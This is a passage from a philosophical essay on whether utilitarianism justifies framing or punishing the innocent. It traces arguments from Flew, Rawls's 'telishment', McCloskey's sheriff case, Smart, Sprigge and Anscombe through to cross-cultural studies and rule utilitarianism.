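Flew, who published a few months after Quinton, gave a more careful account of the word. In a standard case, punishment is unpleasant for the person who undergoes it. It is for an offence, it falls on the offender, human beings impose it, and they do so with an authority that comes from the rules he broke. But the word is vague, and people use it correctly even when one of these features is missing. Flew thought it would be pedantic to object to anyone who spoke of punishing an innocent man in a single case. A whole system of making scapegoats suffer would be different, and hardly anyone would call it a system of punishment. (He also wondered what to call a state that made sure the number of hangings matched the number of murders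 and did not care whom it hanged. Ordinary usage gives no answer.)

If Flew is right, the meaning of "punishment" excludes a general policy of hurting the innocent, but it does not exclude a single case like Carritt's hanging, which is enough for the critics' objection.

The phrase "supposed offender" raises another problem for the argument. Flew said that punishment must be of someone who is at least supposed to have committed the offence, and Benn copied the qualification into his own list. A framed man meets this condition because the whole public supposes that he did it. Yet Benn went on to say that "punishment of the innocent" is a logical impossibility in the word's primary sense. These statements are consistent only if "supposed" means supposed by the officials who impose the penalty. A philosopher may use the word that way, but doing so does not change what happens to the framed man.

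Besides appealing to the definition of punishment, Benn distinguished two things that people might mean by punishing the innocent. The first is to make someone suffer without accusing him of anything, as Britain did when it interned members of a subversive party under Defence Regulation 18B. He thought this was not necessarily wrong, and that critics who call it punishment are applying a condemnation that is appropriate only to something else. The second is to pretend to punish, by manufacturing evidence against a man one knows to be innocent. Benn condemned this because it is a lie and because it treats one innocent person differently from the rest without a relevant reason.

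These are good reasons for condemning a frame-up, and neither mentions desert. But an act utilitarian can't use them as they stand. For him, a lie counts against an act only through its effects, and if hanging this man will prevent ten murders, that is a relevant reason to treat him differently. Benn needs a separate principle that officials must not single people out on false grounds even when it would do good. He had admitted that the criticism, if just, would be conclusive. His short answer was that utilitarian theories of punishment are about punishment and not about every technique that involves suffering. That is true of a theory that deals only with punishment, but it doesn't help someone who accepts the theory because he thinks *every* act should be judged by its effects, since framing a man is an act even if it isn't punishment.

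H. L. A. Hart, the Oxford legal philosopher, called this kind of argument a "definitional stop" in his "Prolegomenon to the Principles of Punishment" (1959), as Thomsen reports in *What is punishment?* (2022). Even if everyone agreed to use "punishment" only for what happens to the guilty, we could still describe what the officials do to Carritt's man as framing him, or as something very like punishment, and ask whether it is right. The utilitarian's answer would be the same as before. Flew had warned against such "definitional jokers", which people produce late in an argument as if they were decisive, and had said that changing a meaning can shift an ethical problem but can't solve it. Bentham, too, had dismissed a dispute of this sort as a question of words.

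The objection also counts against Bradley, who wrote both that punishment without desert is not punishment and that it is an abominable crime. As Flew noticed, if the first statement is true by definition, the second can't be about punishment. Bradley's moral complaint has to be about what someone did to an innocent person, whatever we call it.

Hart wanted to keep the definition of punishment separate from the moral questions of what justifies the institution and who may be punished. He answered the second question with a principle of fair distribution that does not derive from the good punishment does.

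Philosophers have continued to define punishment as something that happens only to offenders, as Thom Brooks did in 2012. Duff (2015), in *How not to Define Punishment*, objected that under such a definition nobody could complain that an innocent prisoner's punishment is unjust. He proposed instead that anyone who punishes must *claim* that the other person is guilty, whether or not the claim is true. An innocent woman convicted on honest but misleading evidence is therefore still punished, though unjustly. If the police have framed her, she may protest that she is a scapegoat and that her punishment is a pretence, and Duff thinks we might agree with her when the fraud is obvious. He left open whether every deliberate frame-up is only a pretence of punishment. A definition is least able to exclude a concealed frame-up, because the fraud is not obvious to anyone outside the plot.

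MirzaeiGhazi argues that fear of a definitional stop is a poor reason for keeping moral ideas out of the definition of punishment, and would define it as a response to *perceived* wrongdoing. Even if that definition is better, Quinton's reply still fails. The dispute with utilitarians was about what an official may do to an innocent man, and no definition changes what their theory requires the official to do.

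### Rawls on practices and the acts within them

John Rawls, who later wrote *A Theory of Justice* (1971), saw the weakness of the argument from definition before Hart named it. Rawls granted that if punishment means penalizing people for breaking rules, it is "logically absurd" to accuse utilitarians of justifying punishment of the innocent. He said the real question is whether their arguments commit them to making innocent people suffer for the good of society, whether or not that is called punishment.

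Rawls's answer starts with a boy who asks his father why a man was put in jail yesterday. The father says that the man robbed a bank and that a court found him guilty. If the boy asks instead why people put each other in jail at all, the father will say something about protecting good people from bad people. Rawls assigned the first kind of answer, which is about the past, to the judge, who asks whether this person broke the law. He assigned the second, which is about the future, to the legislator, who asks whether having such laws and penalties will serve society in the long run.

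For Rawls, utilitarian reasons justify a practice, meaning an activity defined by a system of rules, such as a game, a trial or a parliament. The rules of the practice then justify the particular act. A legislature that chooses to have criminal law chooses something "retributive in form", because courts apply the law by looking back at what people did. The restriction on whom courts may punish rests on legal guilt, not on desert.

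Mäkinen and Kakkuri-Knuuttila (2013), in *The Defence of Utilitarianism in Early Rawls*, read this as combining modified versions of the two traditional views. The retributivist drops the claim that prisons exist to match suffering to wickedness, and the utilitarian no longer asks, case by case, whom it would be useful to punish.

Mabbott had already relied on this distinction in 1939, and Ross had separated fixing a penalty from inflicting it in his 1929 article. According to Rawls, Ross made the distinction again in *The Right and the Good* (1930) but still rejected the utilitarian account, because he thought it could not explain why penalties should be proportionate to offences. Rawls tried to explain why the distinction should matter so much, which required an account of rules.

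On what he called the summary view, a rule is a rule of thumb. Suppose a doctor decides that telling a dying patient the truth would do more harm than good, decides the same way in several similar cases, and so adopts a rule against telling. The rule summarizes those decisions. She could have decided each case without it, and she may set it aside whenever a new case looks different. If people could calculate perfectly and without effort, they would need no such rules.

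The rules of a practice, by contrast, create the acts they govern. Running across a field and sliding counts as stealing a base only in a game of baseball. A batter who asks for a fourth strike because it would be best on the whole this time is either joking or doesn't understand the game. He may argue that baseball would be better with four strikes, but then he is proposing a change in the rules. Rawls thought that rules create trials, convictions and sentences in the same way. A judge who hands down a sentence is making a move in "an elaborate legal game" whose rules do not allow him to defend the sentence by saying that it was useful.

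Rawls applied this to Carritt's claim that "we" might be justified in hanging the innocent man, and asked who "we" are. Somebody must hold the authority to decide that an innocent man shall hang, and the rules of the institution must specify who. Until Carritt describes that institution, nobody can tell whether a utilitarian would approve of it.

Rawls described an institution he called telishment. Its officials may arrange the trial and condemnation of an innocent man whenever they believe that this would best serve society, but only during a wave of crimes like the one he is charged with. Rawls suggested that the power might belong to the judges of the higher courts, consulting the chief of police, the minister of justice and a committee of the legislature.

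Rawls then asked what would check the officials, how anyone could tell whether a particular telishment was authorised, and how the state could limit the risks of so much deception or avoid giving officials the power to telish anyone they like. The public's attitude to every conviction would also change, because people would not know whether a convicted person was being punished or telished, whether to pity him, or whether they might be next. He concluded that a utilitarian justification of telishment is "most unlikely".

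### Must telishment fail, or would it probably fail?

Rawls's "most unlikely" is a prediction, which he supported with sensible guesses about how officials and citizens would behave. He claimed only that thinking about institutions leaves "less danger" of utilitarianism justifying too much.

The guesses are good. Suppose a country of ten million people adopts telishment, and its officials use it once every ten years, each time saving forty lives and taking one. The net gain is thirty-nine lives over a hundred million person-years, which lowers the average person's risk of death by about four in ten million a year. Even if the officials never make a mistake, telishment does more harm than good if the worry it causes outweighs that reduction in risk, and it would not take much worry to do so.

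But the principle of utility does not rule out telishment if the numbers are different. If each telishment saved forty thousand lives, the worry would have to be about a thousand times greater to outweigh the benefit, and a frightened population might prefer to have the institution.

Rawls also argued from deterrence. Punishment works like a price system, he said, and an institution that "punishes" the innocent would be about as useful as a shop in which prices change at random and customers learn the price after they have agreed to buy. The comparison fits a state that hurts people indiscriminately. But known, rare telishment would raise $q$, the risk to those who obey the law, only slightly, and the difference $p-q$ would hardly change, so the case against telishment has to rest mainly on fear and abuse.

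### How much depends on publicity

The fear arises only because people know that officials have the power of telishment. They don't know who the victims are, so they doubt every conviction. In Carritt's story, nobody knows of such a power. Rawls replaced a secret act with a publicly known power to perform secret acts, and much of the harm he described comes from that change.

He did it deliberately. He wrote that Carritt's argument will hold only if utilitarian reasons can justify an institution whose offices and powers are "publicly ascertainable" and which allows officials this kind of discretion. Later in the article he says that it is essential to a practice that people know its rules. The publicity requirement therefore comes from the concept of a practice, not from utilitarianism. The principle of utility can be used to rank a secret power, or a single secret crime by one judge, as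 easily as a statute.

A utilitarian can find reasons to want official powers to be public, as Bentham did. Rawls's questions about checks on the officials become more pressing when nobody outside knows that there is anything to check. A secret committee with a licence to hang the innocent would probably use it against its enemies. Secrecy removes the public's fear, at least until someone talks, but it increases the danger of abuse. Which effect is larger will vary from case to case, and Mabbott's "Keep it dark" is still a possible reply to every item on Rawls's list that depends on the public's state of mind. Later rule utilitarians, who compare rules by the effects of people generally accepting them, face the same difficulty.

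### Stepping outside the practice

Even if no defensible institution would authorise the frame-up, a judge might do it without authority. Rawls thought that an official can't decide what to do in office by appeal to general utility. An official who wants to question the rules takes on a different office, that of critic or reformer, and then asks whether the *practice* should be different.

This is correct about what a judge may say in court. He can't announce that he is convicting an innocent defendant to save lives. But the judge in a concealed frame-up doesn't intend to say so. He is more like a batter who bribes the umpire than one who asks for a fourth strike. A cheat understands the rules and relies on everyone else's belief that he is following them. The fact that baseball doesn't provide for bribes doesn't settle whether the bribe was wrong.

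The judge can ask what the law requires of him, whether the law ought to be changed, and whether to break it secretly this once while leaving it as it is for everyone else. Rawls dealt with the first two questions and came closest to the third in a footnote about a son who made his dying father a promise that nobody else knows of. Rawls let the son consider the practice of promising as a reformer would, leaving aside whether he has any right to. As a reformer, the son will see that people want to be able to give and receive promises of this kind, so the practice should not excuse people for breaking them whenever that seems best. He "will not want to change the practice", and Rawls inferred that he must keep his promise. This inference fails for an act utilitarian, because the son may be glad that the practice allows no such excuse and still do more good by secretly breaking his promise.

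Flew had raised the same difficulty about Mabbott a year earlier, saying that there is no contradiction in accepting a system and proposing an occasional exception to it. Rawls denied that a rule of a practice can have such exceptions, since anything that looks like one must be a further specification of the rule. That may be true of the rules as written, but the judge isn't claiming that they permit his exception. Flew made a better, practical point that exceptional cases "do not arrive labelled as such", so an official can always persuade himself that he has found one. This is a reason to give judges a rule without exceptions.

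Rawls himself allowed one kind of exception. Discussing promises, he said that utilitarians will want every practice to admit the defence that the consequences of abiding by it "would have been extremely severe". If criminal courts are a practice, this defence should apply to them, and a judge could invoke it for punishing an innocent person to prevent a massacre. Writing the defence into the public rules would create a form of telishment reserved for disasters, with many of the drawbacks that Rawls listed, but leaving it unwritten would give officials the kind of discretion that his argument was supposed to take away.

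The argument also applies only to acts that a practice defines, and Rawls thought relatively few acts in moral life are of this kind. The private killer in Foot's variant of the mob case holds no office and conducts no trial, so he has no rules of office to break. A utilitarian can object to the killing only by appealing to its effects.

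## Cases that remove every indirect harm, and the utilitarian replies, 1957–1973

Rawls had asked critics of utilitarianism to describe the institution that would authorise hanging an innocent man. The Australian philosopher H. J. McCloskey instead described people who frame someone once, without authority, and get away with it. His first case, in "An Examination of Restricted Utilitarianism" (1957), concerns a sheriff in a town where a rape has turned white residents against black ones. Most people believe a particular black man is guilty, but the sheriff knows he isn't. By framing him, the sheriff can prevent riots that would probably cost lives and deepen the hatred between the two communities. If he keeps looking for the rapist, the riots will happen and he can only try to contain them.

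McCloskey returned to the sheriff in a note in the journal *Mind* in 1963. J. J. C. Smart, a leading act utilitarian, retells the case in his half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism* (1973). In this version, the riots will kill hundreds of people, and only executing an innocent man can prevent them. If a utilitarian objects that the truth might come out, McCloskey can add that the sheriff has excellent evidence that it won't.

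In 1965 McCloskey replaced the sheriff with a witness, in a passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Punishment*. A utilitarian is visiting an area of racial strife when a black man rapes a white woman. White mobs beat and kill black people, and the police knowingly let them. The visitor was in the area of the crime, so his testimony could get a particular man convicted, and he knows that a quick arrest will stop the killing. McCloskey concluded that a utilitarian must then think he has a duty to give false evidence.

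### What each detail removes

The details answer objections that utilitarians had already made. As in Carritt's case, concealment prevents public alarm and preserves trust in the courts. The visitor in some ways suits McCloskey's purpose better than the sheriff. He holds no office, so his lie corrupts no official. He can testify without helpers who might talk, and he will soon leave, so he is unlikely to lie again. Where the police already help the rioters, there is also less respect for the law to lose.

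Even if the frame-up stays secret, the rapist remains free, and the rioters learn that rioting gets them a quick arrest. In a town like this one, keeping the secret may also do harm, because the false conviction reinforces what the mob already believed about black people. A utilitarian can count all of these effects against the frame-up.

McCloskey could rule out other indirect harms as he ruled out the risk of discovery, by changing the facts of his example. He could add that the rapist died the same night and that the conviction will calm the town for good. A stipulated case is a hypothetical whose facts are fixed so that no indirect harm occurs, and its author can always add another fact. Utilitarians therefore cannot defeat the objection by finding a harm that McCloskey forgot.

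In *A non-utilitarian approach to punishment*, McCloskey (1965) argued that rule utilitarianism is no more satisfactory than act utilitarianism, because both call for unjust punishments when applied consistently. As Smart summarises the reasoning, an unjust system of punishment might be more useful than a just one.

Collective punishment shows how that could happen. In an imagined country, gunmen kill fifty people a year, one in each attack. The police can never catch them but know which village each gunman comes from, and the gunmen care about their neighbours. Parliament passes a law that sends ten people from the gunman's village to prison for a month after every attack, and the number of attacks falls to ten a year. The law saves forty lives a year, while people whom everyone knows to be innocent serve a total of a hundred months in prison each year.

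Most of Rawls's objections to telishment don't apply to this law. It is public, it involves no deception, and nobody has to wonder whether a prisoner is guilty. It might still fail the utilitarian test, since villagers who resent it may join the gunmen. But if that prediction turned out to be false, the best set of rules would include a rule for punishing the innocent. Bentham had defended reprisals against enemy prisoners on similar grounds.

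Two act utilitarians agreed with McCloskey on this point. Sprigge (1965), in *A utilitarian reply to Dr. McCloskey*, which appeared directly after McCloskey's article in *Inquiry*, thought it absurd to answer him by switching to rule utilitarianism, and defended act utilitarianism unmodified. Smart thought the switch would not spare a utilitarian the offensive conclusions. Both therefore had to address whether a single act of framing an innocent person could be right.

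### How small the risk of discovery must be

Utilitarians usually reply that the sheriff might be found out. Smart thought this reply would usually be enough in real cases of this kind, because the loss of respect for law and order would be far worse than even hundreds of painful deaths. The strength of the reply depends on how likely discovery is.

Suppose that a mob will kill five people unless the sheriff frames one. With probability $q$ somebody discovers what he did, and the discovery does as much harm as 400 deaths. If he refuses, five people die. If he frames the man, one person dies for certain and the expected cost of discovery is $400q$ lives. Framing is better only if

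$$1 + 400q < 5,$$

which means that $q$ must be below 1%. If the risk is 2%, framing costs nine lives on average, and a utilitarian sheriff should refuse.

This assumes that the sheriff is certain about the mob. In practice it might disperse by itself, or hang its man and riot anyway. Let $m$ be the amount by which framing reduces the chance of a massacre. If the chance is 90% when he refuses and 20% when he frames someone, $m$ is 0.7. Framing then saves $5m$ lives on average, and it is better only if

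$$q < \frac{5m - 1}{400}.$$

When $m$ is 0.7, the highest acceptable risk of discovery falls from 1% to about 0.6%, and when $m$ is 0.5, it falls below 0.4%. If $m$ is 0.2 or less, even perfect secrecy isn't enough, because the sheriff would kill one person for certain to save at most one on average.

The sheriff would struggle to know that the risk was so low. With six helpers who might each talk independently, the total risk stays under 1% only if each has less than about a 1 in 600 chance of ever talking. The sheriff also can't look up how often frame-ups come to light, because the successful ones are missing from every record.

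With more lives at stake, the sheriff can accept a much larger risk of discovery. If the mob would certainly kill 300 people and nothing else changes, framing is better whenever that risk is below about 75%. Smart could answer that discovery would do far more harm than the loss of 400 lives. But even if it were as bad as losing 3,000, the sheriff could still accept a risk of almost 10%. McCloskey therefore weakened the utilitarian reply by raising the number of deaths to hundreds, before he said anything about secrecy.

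In the stipulated case, $q$ is zero and $m$ is one. The condition for framing becomes $1 < 5$, which is true however much harm discovery would have done, because that harm is multiplied by zero. A utilitarian who says that discovery would cause a million deaths, or destroy the legal system, gets the same result.

### Whether anyone could know the stipulated facts

Sprigge replied that a real person in the visitor's position could not know what McCloskey says the visitor knows. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sprigge argued that a "sensible utilitarian" would be almost certain, based on "well confirmed generalizations", that false evidence would make the man and his family miserable, but would have only a hunch that it would stop the riots. Such a utilitarian would give much more weight to the well-confirmed prediction and so refuse to lie.

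Sprigge argues that $m$ is low, and sometimes it will be low enough to rule out the conviction. But a utilitarian can't ignore an effect just because it is less certain than another. If the visitor thinks there is an even chance that a conviction will stop a mob from killing five people, it saves two and a half lives on average and takes one. He then needs some further reason to refuse, such as the risk of discovery. If 300 people may die, even a one-in-twenty chance of saving them all saves fifteen lives on average.

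Sprigge's argument may also rule out punishing the guilty. A burglar and his family will certainly suffer if he goes to prison, while nobody can say with confidence that this particular sentence will prevent a crime. Sprigge could answer that we have good general evidence that imprisoning burglars prevents burglary. But a sheriff who had seen several mobs go home after an arrest might also have good general evidence that arrests disperse mobs.

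Smart considered a similar objection, that the sheriff knows his victim will die but only thinks it probable that the mob will riot. He rejected it too quickly, because the evidence he gave the sheriff was that nobody would discover what the sheriff had done, which has no bearing on what the mob will do. The case needs a separate stipulation that the mob will certainly riot unless the man hangs. McCloskey supplies such a stipulation by having his witness *know* that an arrest will end the killing.

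Sprigge's reply is good advice for officials, who should distrust anyone who claims to know how a riot will end, but it doesn't show what a utilitarian should do if he knew how it would end.

### Whether fantastic cases are fair tests

Sprigge's second reply would apply even if the visitor knew everything. He complained that McCloskey's examples are often fanciful and lose much of their force as a result. Our horror of framing people developed in ordinary life, where frame-ups go wrong, come to light and serve the private ends of those who arrange them. A reader told to imagine a frame-up without these features may still be reacting to the ordinary kind.

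He accepted that utilitarianism conflicts with common feeling, arguing that it could not claim to offer a critique of moralities if its precepts never clashed with those that come naturally to ordinary people. He also thought his theory had more room for the feelings McCloskey appealed to than McCloskey realised. A utilitarian can be glad that people are horrified by frame-ups, since the horror prevents many bad ones.

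Most of what happens in McCloskey's stories is realistic. White mobs in the American South did kill black people after accusations of rape, sometimes with the help of the police. The unrealistic part is that someone involved knows for certain how events will turn out. Readers may not be able to imagine these familiar events combined with a certainty that nobody has.

But it is hard to tell from a reader's horror whether this has happened. She may not have really accepted that there will be no further harm, or she may have accepted it and still think that framing the man is wrong. If asked, many philosophers who reject the frame-up would say they understand the stipulations perfectly well.

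The doubt about feelings formed in ordinary life also applies to feelings that favour utilitarianism. People learn in ordinary life to care about saving as many lives as possible, just as they learn to hate frame-ups. When Smart discussed the idea that we should discount anti-utilitarian feelings as a product of childhood conditioning, he admitted that approval of the general principle of utility might be a product of conditioning too.

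### What to do, and what makes it wrong

McCloskey and Sprigge were partly answering different questions. Sprigge was mainly concerned with how someone should act when he can't be sure of the results, while McCloskey wanted to know what a utilitarian thinks is wrong with framing a man.

In his essay, Smart calls an act rational if, on the available evidence, it is likely to have the best results, and right if it actually has them. A sheriff who puts the risk of discovery at 2% and refuses to frame anyone acts rationally. But if nobody would have found out, and the mob then kills five people, his act was wrong. A reckless sheriff who framed someone on the same evidence would have acted irrationally but rightly. Warnings about uncertainty can therefore show that officials should nearly always refuse, but not that every frame-up is wrong.

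The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues against Sprigge that framing the man would be wrong because it would be unjust, since he did not commit the rape and does not deserve to be punished for it. Even if framing him would not produce the best balance of happiness, that isn't why it would be wrong.

In this calculation, the utilitarian's reason for not hanging the man is what other people might suffer if they learned he had been framed. When the risk of discovery is 2%, framing him leads to the loss of nine lives on average, and refusing leads to the loss of five. Eight of the nine represent what other people would lose if the truth came out. The ninth is the man's own death, which the five deaths from refusing would outweigh.

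A utilitarian can answer that the theory already gives the innocent man's death the same weight as anyone else's, and that demanding a further reason assumes that utilitarianism is false. This is a fair answer to a critic who simply asserts that injustice is the real reason the frame-up is wrong. But McCloskey's cases offer a way to test that claim. If the frame-up is wrong because of other people's losses, it should stop being wrong when those losses are removed. An author who sets $q$ to zero is holding other things constant, as an experimenter would, to see whether any objection remains. He is not predicting that a real sheriff will ever face such a case.

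Bernard Williams, who wrote the second half of his book with Smart, used examples for a similar purpose. He wanted readers to ask whether they really accepted utilitarianism's "way of looking at the question", as well as whether they agreed with its answer. Someone could agree with Sprigge that the visitor should keep silent but still object to the visitor deciding this by estimating the risk of being found out.

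### Accepting the conclusion

Smart accepted that the sheriff ought to frame the innocent man if McCloskey's facts held. McCloskey had remarked that, as far as he knew, Smart was the only contemporary utilitarian "happy" to accept this. Smart protested mildly that the word made him look "a most reprehensible person". He was not happy about it, but he thought a consistent utilitarian had to admit that he might one day face circumstances in which he ought to be unjust.

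Smart hoped that such circumstances would never be more than a logical possibility. He thought a utilitarian could consistently hope this, because every injustice causes misery and a utilitarian would rather not have to choose the lesser of two evils. He also thought we should probably dislike and fear a sheriff who could bring himself to punish an innocent person, since a man that tough might do terrible things if he were tempted to act wrongly. A utilitarian might prefer to be, and to live among, people too squeamish to do the right act in such an extreme case. R. M. Hare later developed this idea into a theory of moral dispositions. Smart added that, from his own "untutored observation", utilitarians are more trustworthy than most people.

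Smart's main defence was that the opposite conclusion is also hard to accept. Anyone who says the sheriff must refuse has to say that the sheriff must choose the greater misery, "perhaps the very much greater misery", of hundreds of people dying in pain. Smart doubted that a compromise like Ross's, which weighs justice against utility, would help, because he did not see how anyone could balance a serious injustice against hundreds of painful deaths. He thought people simply feel pulled sometimes one way and sometimes the other.

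Smart's comparison is powerful, but it describes the choice in a utilitarian way. He treats both outcomes as misery that the sheriff chooses, even though the sheriff would kill only the one and the rioters would kill the hundreds. Williams called the assumption behind this "negative responsibility", the idea that we are as responsible for what we fail to prevent as for what we do ourselves. Foot's distinction between injuring people and failing to aid them conflicts with this assumption. Someone who accepts her distinction can agree that refusing will lead to more deaths without agreeing that the sheriff is choosing to bring them about. Smart's comparison still has force for anyone who thinks that, with enough lives at stake, it hardly matters who does the killing.

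Smart had in effect conceded that act utilitarianism can't rule out the frame-up in principle.

### Anscombe and Nielsen on refusing at any cost

In "Modern Moral Philosophy" (1958), the article that gave consequentialism its name, G. E. M. Anscombe held that it is unjust by its very nature to have a man judicially punished for something he clearly did not do, and that no expected benefit could make it just. If someone really thought, in advance, that procuring the judicial execution of an innocent person might be worth considering, she wrote, "I do not want to argue with him; he shows a corrupt mind."

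As a reply to Smart, Anscombe's remark is only abuse. It gives no argument to a reader who honestly doesn't know whether the sheriff should let hundreds of people die. It makes more sense as a claim about how good people deliberate. A just judge never treats framing an innocent person as an option whose consequences need weighing. Utilitarians may want judges to be like this, because such judges do less harm. But they can't agree with Anscombe that the consequences would be irrelevant even if they favored the frame-up.

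Anscombe did argue a little in a footnote. She excused anyone who had the thought while actually facing such a choice, as a normally tempted human being. When she read the paper aloud, someone proposed the case of a government that must execute an innocent man or face a hydrogen bomb war. She answered that one could hardly have much hope of averting a war by giving in to people who would make such a demand. She also objected that those who invent these cases assume only two options, complying or openly defying the threat. The government might instead pretend to comply and arrange for the man to escape.

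This point is close to Sprigge's doubt about what anyone could know and has the same weakness, because an author can stipulate that the escape would fail. Anscombe's position didn't depend on that point, because if the execution is unjust whatever the consequences, the number of options doesn't matter.

Kai Nielsen defended consequentialism against moral absolutes in "Against Moral Conservatism" (1972). Byas finds two replies to the mob case in the paper. The first is the familiar argument that word would eventually get out and harm the legal system. McCloskey's stipulation of secrecy removes most of that indirect harm.

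His second reply was that accepting the conclusion looks less perverse when compared with refusing to punish an innocent person whatever the consequences. Byas gives the example of a choice between punishing an innocent person and letting the universe be destroyed, where refusing to punish is hard to defend.

This is a strong objection to Anscombe but a much weaker one to other critics. Ross had already allowed that it might be right to punish an innocent man to save a whole nation, and he could still condemn hanging one to save five. His position resembles what philosophers now call threshold deontology, on which a prohibition holds until the harm from obeying it passes some limit. An act utilitarian has no such limit, so once the indirect harms are gone and other things are equal, he must hang one innocent person to save two. Even if nearly everyone would make an exception to save the universe,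 it doesn't follow that they should make one to save two people.

### How much the common reaction proves

McCloskey rejected utilitarian punishments partly because they are "unacceptable to the common moral consciousness". This raises the questions of why that reaction should count against a theory and how common it is.

Smart had once been inclined to reply "so much the worse for the common moral consciousness". He doubted that ethics works like science, where we normally expect theories to fit observations because observations are more secure. He thought that moral principles express attitudes, and he saw no reason why an attitude to a particular case should have more authority than general benevolence. But he admitted that McCloskey's example drew him some way towards the opposite view. He suggested that upbringing may have given us conflicting attitudes, so that no ethical theory could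 satisfy all of them.

Psychologists have found other reasons for caution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* (2006) describes an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the programmes were described by the number of people saved, most subjects preferred saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving everyone, but most preferred the gamble when the same programmes were described by the number who would die. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order in which people read moral cases affects their judgements, even when the readers are professional philosophers and the cases are well known in their field.

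These experiments suggest that a philosopher should be careful about treating his own reaction as evidence of what everyone thinks, though they did not test the mob case and don't show that every moral judgement is unstable. The same entry recommends testing responses to a case with different wordings and groups of people. A moral theory may have to account for a response that nearly everyone shares, but theorists may be able to disregard responses that vary with wording or culture.

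John Doris and Alexandra Plakias discussed a study of this kind, by Peng and colleagues, in 2008. According to Fitzpatrick's *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology* (2014), the researchers gave a version of the mob case to Chinese undergraduates and to American undergraduates of European descent. A murder has taken place in a town with a history of ethnic violence. Unless the authorities punish someone immediately, the townspeople will riot and many people will die. The authorities don't know who the murderer is, and they decide to frame an innocent man. The researchers asked the students whether this was the right thing to do.

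The Americans tended to say that it was not, while the Chinese students tended to say that it was and that the townspeople were responsible for the man's punishment. The two groups did not differ significantly in their answers to factual questions, including whether the innocent man would suffer and whether the riots would have caused pain and suffering.

Doris and Plakias used the result against moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths that careful inquiry can discover. Many realists expect people to agree once they are rational, impartial and well informed. Yet the two groups seemed to agree about the facts, had nothing at stake in an imaginary town, and still disagreed about what was right.

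The agreement about facts may not go far enough. People can agree that a hanged man suffers and that riots hurt people, yet disagree about the points in the utilitarian dispute, which are whether the frame-up would be discovered, how much damage discovery would do, and whether the mob would come back. None of the questions that Fitzpatrick mentions covers these points. If the American students expected cover-ups to fail and the Chinese students expected them to succeed, both groups could have applied the utilitarian test and reached different answers. The study would need a version in which everyone believes that discovery is impossible before we could learn much from it about McCloskey's stipulated case.

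Fitzpatrick also thinks the groups agreed about more than their answers suggest. The Chinese students tended to blame the townspeople for what happened to the man, so they seem to have cared about his liberty. Perhaps both groups valued individual liberty and community harmony but weighed them differently. *Magistrates, Mobs, and Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends realism differently, by arguing that the mob case brings out partiality and other cognitive defects that ideal judges would not have.

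The evidence is thin in any case. Fitzpatrick cites it as unpublished data, and nobody seems to have published a replication. The participants were students, so their answers can't show what most Chinese or American people think.

*The Other Side of the Tracks*, a Sixth Tone article on moral psychology in China, reports that Chinese respondents were less willing than British respondents to kill one person to save five. It also describes a study by Peng and Liu in which people with more traditional Chinese views were more influenced by concern for personal relationships. If the students in the mob study approved of the frame-up because it kept the peace between neighbours, they were not necessarily trying to save the greatest number.

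There is better evidence of cultural differences in the ideas philosophers use to *explain* why framing someone in the mob case is wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Linda Abarbanell and Marc Hauser found that rural Mayan people in Chiapas, Mexico, did not judge harmful actions to be worse than equally harmful failures to act, though urban Mayan people nearby did. Foot's explanation of why the judge may not frame anyone relies on a closely related distinction. H. Clark Barrett and colleagues compared ten societies in 2016 and found that a person's intentions made a large difference to moral judgements in some, and little or none in others. People who give intentions little weight might see little difference between framing an innocent man and convicting him by mistake.

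Neither these differences nor widespread agreement would settle whether Foot was right, but the differences make it risky to rest the prohibition on the claim that everybody shares it. A critic of utilitarianism who gives up that claim can still argue, as Ross did, that a man who has respected other people's rights keeps his own. The Chinese students' answer is also a problem for the utilitarian who welcomes it, because although they may have approved of the frame-up, they held someone responsible for it, as people do when they think a man has been wronged.

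## Rules, trained dispositions and secrecy since 1959

Smart had conceded that an act utilitarian might have to frame an innocent man. Utilitarians who wanted a firmer prohibition therefore tried evaluating, for example, the rules a society accepts, the character of its judges or the design of its institutions instead of single acts.

### What a rule is worth

For a rule utilitarian, a judge who frames someone acts wrongly if the best rules forbid it, even when the frame-up does more good than harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) calls this "full" rule-consequentialism. Most act utilitarians accept only a "partial" version, which uses rules as a decision procedure but not to determine which acts are wrong. A judge following either version would refuse the mob, but for an act utilitarian that refusal is still wrong if the frame-up would have had better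 consequences.

In 1959 the American philosopher Richard Brandt compared rules by what would happen if people complied with them. But accepting a rule has effects beyond compliance. A rule against framing people reassures citizens who will never go to court, even in years when no judge is tempted to break it. Rule utilitarians therefore began to compare rules by the effects of people accepting them, and from 1963 Brandt also counted the burden of teaching them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Code A is worth $n$ once people have accepted it, and the more complicated Code B is worth $n+5$. Teaching A lowers its value by 1 and teaching B lowers its value by 7, so A is the better code, with a value of $n-1$ compared with $n-2$ for B.

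The same arithmetic applies to judges. Suppose a strict rule forbids them to punish anyone they know to be innocent, while a flexible rule lets them punish an innocent person when that would do more good. Over a generation, the flexible rule leads to ten frame-ups that each save four lives on balance and twenty that each kill someone for nothing. The flexible rule therefore saves twenty lives overall. But everyone knows that judges follow it, so every convicted person's family has reason to doubt the verdict. The state must also train judges to recognise a useful frame-up without making them readier to arrange a corrupt one. In a country of millions, these drawbacks would very probably outweigh the twenty lives saved.

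Secrecy doesn't make the flexible rule easier to defend. McCloskey could stipulate that nobody would ever learn what his sheriff did, but a rule utilitarian has to consider what would happen if nearly everyone accepted a rule permitting such acts. That acceptance would cause indirect harm even if the act itself caused none. Being able to count this harm is rule utilitarianism's main advantage in the dispute, though it depends on judging rules by their general acceptance. McCloskey also complained that the most useful rules might themselves be unjust, and whether they are still depends on how much benefit and harm each rule would produce.

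### Exceptions and rule worship

Suppose that framing someone does the most good in circumstances C. "Never frame anyone except in C" then looks like a better rule than "Never frame anyone". The same reasoning supports an exception for every other useful frame-up, until the rule forbids only the frame-ups that do more harm than good, just as act utilitarianism does. David Lyons made this argument in *Forms and Limits of Utilitarianism* (1965). Hare (1978), in *Moral Conflicts*, agreed that if rules can be as specific as we like, rule utilitarianism and act utilitarianism are in effect the same.

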